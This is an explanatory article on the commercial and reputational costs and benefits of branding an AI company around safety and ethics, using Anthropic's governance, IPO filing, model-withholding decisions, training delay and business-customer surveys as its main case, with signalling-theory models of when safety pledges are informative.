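# The costs and benefits of branding an AI company around safety and ethics

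## What safety branding is and who it addresses

Safety branding is the practice of presenting a company to the public as more careful or more ethical than its rivals. In artificial intelligence (AI), it dates back to the start of several leading laboratories, whose founders said that the technology could do great harm and that they meant to build it more responsibly than others would. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, has relied on it most. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had a safety team before it had a product. Hours before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its president, Daniela Amodei, said in a speech at Nasdaq that a "safety-first" culture set it apart from other technology companies.

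Companies hope that a reputation for safety and ethics will bring them customers, recruits and goodwill from officials. It can also bring closer scrutiny and lawsuits that quote the company's own words. Arguments about which effect is larger are often confused because people use "safety" to mean what a company says, what it does, what it has promised in writing or what its legal form requires of it.

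### Claims, conduct, policy and legal form

Branding consists of the claims a company makes in speeches, executives' essays and the wording of its website, as distinct from its safety practice, such as the tests it runs before a release, the sales it turns down, or how long it waits when a test goes badly.

Most large AI laboratories now publish a frontier safety framework, a written policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023 and revised several times since. A framework is a promise about future practice, specific enough that outsiders can later check whether the company kept it. But the company still has to carry out the framework, and can rewrite it.

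A company's legal structure determines who can make its directors do what. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Directors of this kind of for-profit company must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth, so the directors' duty to shareholders pushed them to sell, whatever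 they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other factors.

They could also have sold anyway. Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit corporation form gives directors latitude without making them accountable to anyone new, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so the form alone does not distinguish the two rivals.

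Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they control Class T stock, whose only real use is to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. By the time of the listing, Class T gave them the right to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders have the deciding vote on nearly everything else. Through a jointly owned company, they hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote, which issuing more stock cannot dilute (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

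Whether the trustees could win a dispute with the company's owners is less clear. The 2023 design included "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details and so had not shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes. On October 7, 2026, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public still. One of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was also vacant, which left three directors on each side and a tie-breaking vote with the chief executive. After the S-1 came out, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees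 together can overrule the Trust.

The phrase "an independent trust elects the majority of our board" describes a legal arrangement, but it is also branding, and it suggests more security than the arrangement provides. Trustees who can replace most of a board still have leverage that outsiders at other companies lack.

### Four imaginary firms

Suppose a firm tests its models thoroughly and holds back the ones that fail, but never mentions doing either. It has safety practices but no safety branding. Outsiders have no reason to trust it, but they also can't accuse it of hypocrisy. Real examples are hard to name because almost anyone who knew of one would have learned of it from some disclosure.

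Now let the firm do the same work and advertise it. This is safety branding, and it is true. The word carries no accusation.

Safety-washing means claiming more care about safety than a company's conduct supports, as when a firm skimps on testing but advertises its care anyway. Such a firm may look just like an honest one for years, because both give the same speeches and publish similar documents. Safety-washing also comes in degrees, and even a company that does more for safety than any of its rivals can overstate what it does.

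The last case is a firm that warns of danger without claiming to be safe. Strictly, this is not safety branding, because the warning is about the technology rather than the company. In practice, people move from one to the other very easily. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude that begins with a warning that AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. The company then justifies building AI by arguing that, if the technology is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave the place to others. It is branding itself when it claims to be one of those developers. Lansing thinks the warnings themselves are good public relations, because a suspicious public is inclined to trust a company that talks openly about its own dangers.

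The S-1 is a harder case, because securities law requires a company to describe its risks whether or not it wants a reputation for candour. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the next longest in the same comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, so length alone is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes catastrophe. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it discussed existential risk only briefly.

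### What each audience can see

The risk disclosures in Anthropic's S-1 address investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the rest of the public, which bears risks of its own, gets no equivalent document. The complaint applies well beyond the S-1, because AI companies make safety claims to everyone, and audiences differ greatly in their means of checking them.

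Customers quickly find out how often a model refuses requests or makes things up, and a large business can negotiate contract terms or an audit. But customers do not see how the company trained the model or which internal tests it failed. Investors can now read Anthropic's securities filings, where a false statement is legally riskier than in a speech, but they can do little with what they learn except sell their shares. Anthropic told buyers of its ordinary shares, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote.

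Staff see the most of a company's work, which is why a researcher's resignation over safety makes news. But Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, each of whom knows only part of what it does, and they may be coming to see less. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a warning in the filing that the company could lose visibility into its own operations as its models write more of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. The company added that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, meaning how far they pursue the goals their developers intend.

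Officials can ask for private briefings, and as buyers they learn what a company will refuse to sell them. Campaigners have to work from public documents, leaks and former employees, though they often read the documents more carefully than anyone else. The LessWrong account of Anthropic's board, for example, came largely from the company's certificate of incorporation. Rival companies are probably the hardest audience to fool, because they read the same documents and know from their own work what careful testing requires.

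What a company writes to attract safety researchers will also reach fund managers and generals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as the company's attempt to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, by playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If that reading is right, Anthropic toned the brand down for investors. A readiness to give up profit appeals to safety researchers, but some investors might see it as a reason not to buy.

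### How the laboratories have presented themselves

The earliest example began as a term in Google's 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise about how their technology would be used. According to a former employee's essay in Transformer, co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that the agreement ruled out "military or intelligence purposes". Time describes the promise as covering military and surveillance uses. Outsiders know the term mainly through accounts like these. In 2018 DeepMind also publicly pledged not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

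The commitments weakened over time. Time reports that DeepMind staff circulated a letter in 2024 asking their leaders to cut off military users and set up a new governance body, and that three months later Google had done neither. In February 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed a passage from its published AI principles that ruled out applications likely to cause harm. Google later signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and the employee who wrote the Transformer essay resigned after spending months trying to prevent it.

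Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, arguing that a laboratory with no need to earn a return could put humanity's benefit first. Its 2018 charter committed it to a specific sacrifice, which is unusual in a corporate ethics statement. If another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

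Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a technology. Some of those employees also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's brand was therefore a comparison with OpenAI from the start. The company has since added the theory of a "race to the top", which claims that one company's visible safety practices push its rivals to match them. The usual example is frontier safety frameworks, which spread from one laboratory to the next.

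Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two partners in June 2024, takes safety branding about as far as it can go. The company put safety in its name and said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. This plan removes the pressure of quarterly sales but leaves customers with no product to examine.

Meta and xAI promoted themselves on openness and truth-seeking rather than on being more cautious than their rivals. Meta released models that anyone could download and modify, and Mark Zuckerberg also argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them. Musk, who had left OpenAI, launched xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe and promised a model that would seek the truth without worrying about political correctness. He has warned for years that AI might destroy humanity,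 and he also argued that a truth-seeking system would be less likely to do so.

Anthropic, which brands itself around safety, went public on November 19, 2026. Google had also gone public with a stated ideal, but the motto in its 2004 prospectus, "Don't Be Evil", was not binding. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the few others already on the market, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were far smaller. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares, priced at $83, closed the day at $97.17, which gave the company a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's calculation in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Outside its San Francisco headquarters, more than 100 protesters demanded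 a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

### Two hypotheses, and why they are hard to test

One hypothesis is that safety branding increases trust. Most audiences cannot check what happens inside an AI lab, so they rely on reputation, and a company known for being careful sells more, hires better people and is received more favorably by government. The competing hypothesis is that safety branding invites attack. When a company claims a high standard, critics can judge it by that standard, its failures become more newsworthy, and political opponents have something to attack.

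Safety branding can both help and hurt a company, perhaps with different audiences, so the question is which effect is larger. Anthropic has effectively endorsed both views. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially and to get AI companies to compete on safety, which presupposes that someone rewards it. In its S-1, the company listed its positions on AI regulation and safety among the things that could bring scrutiny and political backlash. Risk sections routinely list things that may never happen, so most of this is weak evidence that anything has. A few of the sentences that Lansing quotes describe things that have already happened, and those deserve more weight. The company wrote that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for scrutinizing it more closely than they do less transparent competitors.

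Such statements are difficult to turn into a measured effect, first because there are so few companies. Perhaps half a dozen laboratories in the United States compete at the frontier, and only one, Anthropic, has made safety the centre of its public identity for most of its history while selling a product on a large scale. Much of the evidence about safety branding in AI is therefore evidence about Anthropic, and it is hard to separate the effects of the branding from those of the company's other peculiarities.

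The effects of safety branding are hard to isolate because of confounding: model quality and other factors change at the same time and could produce the same results by themselves. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is an example. Revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, a slowdown for the company. In September, a researcher publicly quit over safety, and an appeals court ruled against the company in its dispute with the Pentagon. A reader could cite the slowdown as evidence that the brand hurt Anthropic, or the 45% growth as evidence that it helped. Mowshowitz explains the quarter without mentioning the brand, citing customers' dislike of several recent Anthropic models, OpenAI's impressive new model, and a possible seasonal dip in demand.

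The record listing is also hard to interpret, because investors that year were willing to pay enormous sums for technology companies, whatever the companies said about ethics. SpaceX, which is not known as a safety brand, had raised about $75 billion in June and ended its first day of trading worth $2.1 trillion.

Companies also choose their own brands, which makes a brand's effects hard to isolate. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they had a product, and they hired their early staff largely from people who shared that concern. If those employees turned out unusually loyal, the cause might be the brand, the work itself, or the kind of person who applied. Commercial success can also strengthen the brand. Anthropic has argued that such success helps pay for the frontier models its safety research depends on. A successful laboratory can therefore afford more of the research that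 makes its brand believable, so sales and the brand's credibility would rise together even if the brand attracted no customers.

Some comparisons partly avoid this problem. A company sometimes changes what it says while its product stays the same, or the reverse. Researchers can also show people different descriptions of the same model and measure whether trust changes. Other industries provide a larger sample, since far more companies have marketed their ethics over a much longer time, although customers can judge a product like soap more easily than they can judge an AI model.

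## When a safety claim tells the public anything

Outsiders have little direct evidence of how careful an AI lab is, because the worst failures are rare and labs keep most records of their safety work internal. Published test scores are of limited help. *Safetywashing* (2024), which studied safety benchmarks across dozens of models, found that scores on many of these benchmarks rise with a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it. A company can therefore raise its safety scores by making its model more capable, then announce progress on safety without having worked on it.

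*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, summarizes George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and bad cars take over. A lab that spends heavily on safety work nobody can see has the same problem as the owner of a good car. Michael Spence, who shared the prize with Akerlof, showed how such a seller might escape this problem by doing something visible and costly that a worse seller would not do.

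*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) retells Spence's education example, in which an employer who cannot observe ability offers a high wage to anyone with a certain level of schooling and a low wage to everyone else. If schooling is sufficiently harder for less able workers, the able ones get it and the others take the low wage. If it were equally hard for everyone, a diploma would not be evidence of ability, however difficult it was to earn.

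*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) concludes that declarations of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. They do so only if the companies that make them reliably behave better than the companies that don't. Words alone would be enough if both sides wanted the same thing. The paper describes a game in which one player sees a coin land and the other has to guess the result. If both win when the guess is right, they will eventually settle on a code, and any code will do. AI labs and the public don't share a goal in this way, because a lab wants people to think it careful whether or not it is.

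### A pledge that a careless firm would not copy

Applying Spence's argument to AI labs takes only three numbers. Suppose a lab can pledge to hold back any model that fails certain tests, and outsiders can see whether it keeps the pledge. The lab gains B from making the pledge. Keeping it costs a careful lab c1 and a careless lab c2. c2 is larger because the careful lab already employs testers and would have held back some of those models anyway, while the careless lab has to hire testers and give up launches it wanted.

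Each firm pledges if the gain exceeds its cost, so the pledge separates them only when

c1 < B < c2.

Take c1 = 60 and c2 = 150. The figures are illustrative, and the units could be millions of dollars or anything else.

| Gain from the pledge (B) | Careful firm's net gain | Careless firm's net gain | Who pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | −100 | Neither |
| 100 | 40 | −50 | The careful firm only |
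| 200 | 140 | 50 | Both |

At B = 100, anyone who hears the pledge can infer that the firm is careful. At B = 200, both firms make the pledge, so it no longer helps anyone tell them apart. Neither firm's character has changed, but the market has grown, and a reputation for care is worth more in a bigger market. Market growth can therefore make a useful signal uninformative. The public may still be safer at B = 200, since both firms now keep the pledge, but it can no longer use the pledge to judge which firm to trust on matters the pledge doesn't cover.

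Attentive listeners would slow this down, because they would discount a pledge once they knew that careless firms were making it too. Suppose half of all firms are careful, and a pledge earns a full gain of 200 multiplied by the share of pledging firms that are careful. If every firm pledged, a pledge would earn only 100, which is less than a careless firm's cost of 150, so some careless firms would drop out. They would stop dropping out when a third of them still pledged, because three in four pledging firms would then be careful and a pledge would earn exactly 150. As the market grows and the full gain rises, the signal weakens gradually, and it disappears once the full gain reaches 300, because every careless firm then pledges.

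The assumption most likely to fail for AI is that c2 is larger than c1. A lab that waits six weeks to train a model loses whatever its rivals can take from it in that time, which depends more on its market position than on how careful it is. A careless lab that had already fallen behind might lose less by waiting than a careful lab in the lead. Rosenstock worries that the most informative signals may cost so much that no company can send them and stay competitive. B would then be below c1, and even the careful firm would send no signal.

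### Claims with nothing behind them

A chief executive can say that safety comes first and change nothing. The claim costs both firms roughly zero to make, so the only thing that might stop the careless firm is fear of exposure. If p is the chance of exposure and L is the loss that would follow, the careless firm keeps quiet only when

p × L ≥ B.

With a 0.3 chance of exposure and a loss of 250, the expected loss is 75. That is too little to deter a careless firm when B = 100, because the firm still gains 25 on average. Raising the chance of exposure to 0.4 would be just enough. If the market grew until B reached 200, the chance would have to be 0.8. This is one reason to place outside evaluators inside labs, where they are more likely to notice a false claim.

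*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses game theory to model an AI race in which developers may commit to act safely. Those who commit and then cut corners risk punishment, either from a competitor that kept its commitment or from an outside institution. Developers who never committed face no punishment for acting unsafely. This gives careless developers a reason not to commit, which makes the absence of a commitment informative.

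Penalties for false safety claims are uncertain and slow, which leaves room for safety-washing. Scholars use several overlapping terms for it, including ethics-washing. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics-washing as using ethics as a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. The company publishes principles, but product roadmaps, release schedules and partnerships determine what it does. The study also notes that companies favor words such as "safety" and "trust" over more political language about justice. Its definition suggests testing a principle by asking whether it has ever changed a release date or lost the company a contract.

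Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, writes mainly about firms that exaggerate what their AI can do, but also counts "governance-based washing" as a type of AI washing. Elsayed expects AI washing to bring short-term gains and severe long-term damage to reputation and trust, though the paper is conceptual and measures neither. The damage depends on someone finding out, and with a detection probability *p* of 0.3, most offenders go undetected.

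Critics also disagree about what the word "safety" should cover. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, has accused Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety". Khlaaf objects that its policies have concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. A company could keep every promise in its framework and still fall short of Khlaaf's definition of safety. The complaint also has some force within Spence's model, because a careless firm can copy a promise about an ability that no model yet has, at no cost until a model acquires it.

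### The balance for the company

A claim can be honest and informative and still be bad for business. For the company that makes it, the overall result is

gains from each audience − cost of keeping the pledges − (chance of a lapse × extra loss the claim causes).

The audiences are customers, investors, recruits, officials and the wider public, and the gain from any of them can be negative.

The last term counts only the extra loss that comes from having made the claim. If two labs suffer the same data leak, both will lose customers, but a lab that had advertised its security may also face mockery in the press and a lawsuit that quotes its advertisements. The extra loss could be negative if a good reputation led people to forgive the lab more readily.

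A careful firm might gain 100 from its audiences, spend 60 on keeping its pledges, and lose an extra 250 if it lapsed. With a 10% chance of a lapse, it comes out 15 ahead on average. With a 20% chance, it loses 10. A small drop in reliability can therefore make the brand a liability, even if the firm is sincere. Stricter pledges make this harder to manage, since they probably impress people more but are also easier to break.

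### Cheap and costly acts

CSET, a Georgetown University research center for security and emerging technology, defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. In a 2023 brief, it sorted costly signals in AI into four kinds. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. Sunk costs are paid at the start, as when a company builds testing facilities. Installment costs come later, through continuing obligations such as verification. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the company can recover them over time. Under CSET's definition, a public commitment is costly only if someone will notice the company backing down and punish it.

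A company risks little by issuing general warnings about AI. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), published in September before the company's S-1 became public, argued that discussing existential risk had done Anthropic unusually little harm and had helped it stand out from its rivals. The article predicted that in the prospectus, where the same words would carry legal liability, the company would recast extinction as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and other ordinary business risks. When the filing came out, Mowshowitz noticed that it mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treated most alignment problems as prosaic. Anthropic seems to have spoken more carefully once its words could create legal liability.

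Even a company that sincerely wants the option of an industry-wide slowdown also gives up nothing by calling for it, at least until other companies agree. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* covered Anthropic's call in June 2026 for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

A company's published safety policy gives the public some evidence of how careful it is, but only limited evidence. A frontier safety framework restricts what a company can do, but it costs the company money only when a test result requires it to delay something profitable. The company can avoid that cost by rewriting the framework first, as Anthropic did when it weakened a central pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Joint pledges are even less useful for comparing companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes eight commitments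 that 15 leading AI companies made to the US government in 2023, on matters such as testing before release and the security of their systems. Signing may have changed what some of them did, but it could not show which company was most careful because all 15 had signed.

Holding back a finished product costs more. Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude until a competitor had released something similarly capable, and CSET's brief treated the delay as a costly signal that the company would not join a rush to market. A better-documented case began on April 7, 2026, when, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The company announced that it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at cyberattacks. Instead, it gave selected technology companies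 access through Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their defenses before attackers had anything comparable.

Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, which a lab interested only in revenue would have been reluctant to do. But the cost was reducible, in CSET's sense. On June 9 the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Its head of product management for research told Fortune (2026) that it did so because it had become more confident in its safeguards. The company had therefore postponed many of the sales it seemed to be giving up, and two months of headlines about a model too dangerous to release may have helped it recover the rest. The safeguards also made the product worse for customers with legitimate work in biology and cybersecurity, because Fable 5 blocks responses in high-risk areas of those fields and in most cases passes the question to a weaker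 model.

Anthropic's refusal of terms the Pentagon wanted is a clearer case of a costly act, because it put existing government business at risk. Amodei claims the company has made many such sacrifices of revenue or commercial lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Forced acts shouldn't count as evidence, because a careless company would have done the same.

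### The six-week training delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial"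 when leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which it considers a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is this small because Anthropic postponed one training run while the rest of its research continued.

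Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Lifland thinks this could matter more. If the company kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

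Some critics found the offer absurd. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had first understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 after the new essay.

These estimates measure how much the delay protects the public, not what it reveals about Anthropic. A costly signal can be informative even if it has no other use, just as schooling could sort Spence's workers without teaching them anything. The delay's value as a signal depends on how much it cost Anthropic and whether it would have cost a careless rival more.

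The share price suggests that investors did not think Anthropic's delay would cost it much. The stock rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.9% at $106.45 (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If companies could count on that reaction, careless ones would announce delays too. But other factors may have raised the price that day. The Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) mentions bargain hunting, because the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. AI stocks also rallied more widely, with Alphabet up 7.4%, and news came out that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Nobody can say how much of the 15.9% rise came from the delay, or be sure that the delay's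 effect was positive.

Outsiders also had trouble telling whether the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it might be safety-washing, since Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the statement so publicly that an employee would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using it as cover to race ahead. As with any unbacked claim, this argument depends on how likely a lie is to be exposed and how much the company would lose if it were. The risk of exposure and the potential loss are both probably higher here than for a vague slogan, since many employees would know whether a training run had started.

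A less prominent part of the announcement fits Spence's condition better. Nolan reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Any lab that does this loses model-building work, but a lab that wants safety research gets something it values in return, while a careless lab gets little except publicity and so loses more overall. The number is modest for a company of more than 5,000 people, and outsiders will find it hard to check what the 100 are doing in six months' time.

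The delay went slightly beyond what Anthropic had led investors to expect. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that, apart from admitting evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did.

### Whether warnings of danger are advertising

Sam Altman gave the best-known version of this accusation in April 2026, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling the targets a shelter for $100 million. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

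1. A company that calls its model dangerous implies that the model is powerful.
2. Customers and investors want powerful models.
3. So warnings bring in more money than they cost.
4. The company issues them for that reason, and the public should disregard them.

The danger Mythos poses does imply that it is powerful, because a model that can find security holes for attackers can also find them for defenders, who will pay for that. The same inference doesn't hold for warnings about extinction, which mostly concern systems that do not exist yet. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%. State of AI reports that he also called the risk from current models low and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These statements seem unlikely to persuade a bank to buy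 Claude.

Customers want powerful models, but they also want a reliable supplier, and a reputation for danger can interrupt supply. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred anyone who was not a US national from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the order covered even foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day after the order, and the government lifted the last restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. Officials might have acted even if Anthropic had given no warning, because the models' abilities were alarming enough. But a company that publicizes those abilities may attract government attention as well as customers.

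Whether warnings earn more than they cost is therefore an empirical question, and the S-1 is some evidence that Anthropic had doubts. The filing discussed extinction only briefly, although a record stock offering was the time to emphasize it if such talk sold shares. State of AI makes a similar point about Hubinger's statement, which came weeks before the expected filing. Underwriters spend money to prevent that kind of headline. But lawyers may have toned down the filing for reasons unrelated to sales, and a message that puts off fund managers could still appeal to software buyers or recruits.

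Motives are probably mixed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Altman has an obvious interest in belittling a competitor, and he has also warned that AI could cause human extinction. When he appealed for calmer public debate about AI after an attack on his home, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had inflamed the debate in the first place.

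Even a purely commercial motive for a warning would not show that the danger is unreal. A locksmith profits from warning people about burglars, but burglars still exist. The public should discount the warning as evidence that the company is careful, because a careless company could issue the same warning and get the same publicity. Judging whether the danger is real requires evidence about the models. In the case of Mythos Preview, the companies in Project Glasswing could try the model on their own software.

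## Customers, investors and public trust

Anthropic's leaders have long said that safety helps them sell. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, argued that the focus on safety was helping the company win over big business. Dario Amodei told him that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety research and models companies want to buy, because businesses value trust and reliability.

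Anthropic's brand wins a sale only if buyers know that the company presents itself as the careful one, care about safety when they choose a model, and mean roughly what Anthropic means by "safety". They must also choose differently because of the brand, rather than approve of the company and then buy whichever model writes the best code. If any of these conditions isn't met, Anthropic may still sell a great deal, but for other reasons.

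### Whether buyers know the brand

The polling company Morning Consult asked people who choose AI products for their employers about eight brands and 18 needs that might lead a business to buy AI. It separated business decision-makers, who control budgets, from IT decision-makers. Pink reports in *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage* that 56–57% connected Anthropic with at least one need. About half had never used its products, and only 24–27% had used them in the previous four weeks, the lowest share of the eight brands.

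People who had used Anthropic's products connected it with many more needs. IT decision-makers among them connected it with 9.1 of the 18 needs on average, close to Google's 9.7. Anthropic also had the highest share of buyers expecting to use it in the next year among the smaller brands, at 52–53%.

The survey deserves some caution. Pink gives no sample size or dates, and Morning Consult sells this kind of research to the companies it ranks. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Pink reports that 56% of IT decision-makers connect Anthropic with 8.1 needs each, which averages about 4.5 connections per IT decision-maker. With eight brands and 18 needs, each person can make at most 144 connections, so Anthropic's share should be at least 3%. Pink puts it at 1.9–2.2%, so the figures probably describe different groups of respondents.

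Other data make Anthropic look much larger. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Ramp, a corporate card company that can see what its clients pay for. However, Ramp's clients are not a random sample of businesses. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, had earlier estimated that Anthropic held about a third of the business market and OpenAI a quarter. OpenAI told Kahn that the numbers were unreliable and that it had more than a million business customers, while Anthropic claimed 300,000.

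A company can lead in revenue without being widely known if its customers spend heavily. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic told investors that it earned $3.1 billion from developers who build its models into their own software, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI. Many people also use Claude without choosing it, because Microsoft, Salesforce or Amazon has put it inside a product they already had. Anthropic's brand can influence the engineers and executives who made those deals, but it has little chance to influence the people who use the products.

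### What businesses mean by safety

Buyers seem to care about trust. In Morning Consult's survey, "trustworthy AI" was the need that most often led businesses to look for an AI product. But Anthropic had no clear advantage on this need, scoring −1 among business decision-makers and +1 among IT decision-makers.

Scores of this kind usually measure whether people connect a brand with a need more or less often than the brand's size and the need's popularity would predict. A score near zero therefore means that people connected Anthropic with the need about as often as expected for a brand of its size. Low awareness can't explain the score, because the measure already adjusts for awareness.

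Anthropic did better on more specific needs. Business decision-makers gave it +3 for reliability and +6 for governance that would satisfy an auditor, where Google and OpenAI both scored between −4 and −6. IT decision-makers gave it +6 for innovation under proper controls and +11 for helping an organization agree on how to adopt AI. Its worst scores were for measurable value, at −7 and −5.

One explanation is that every AI company calls its products trustworthy, so the word no longer helps buyers tell them apart, whereas customers can ask to see an audit trail. Another is that businesses trust suppliers whose products have worked for them before. Pink treats the result as a marketing problem and advises Anthropic to connect "responsible AI" explicitly with AI that a business can rely on. This advice would be unnecessary if buyers already equated the two.

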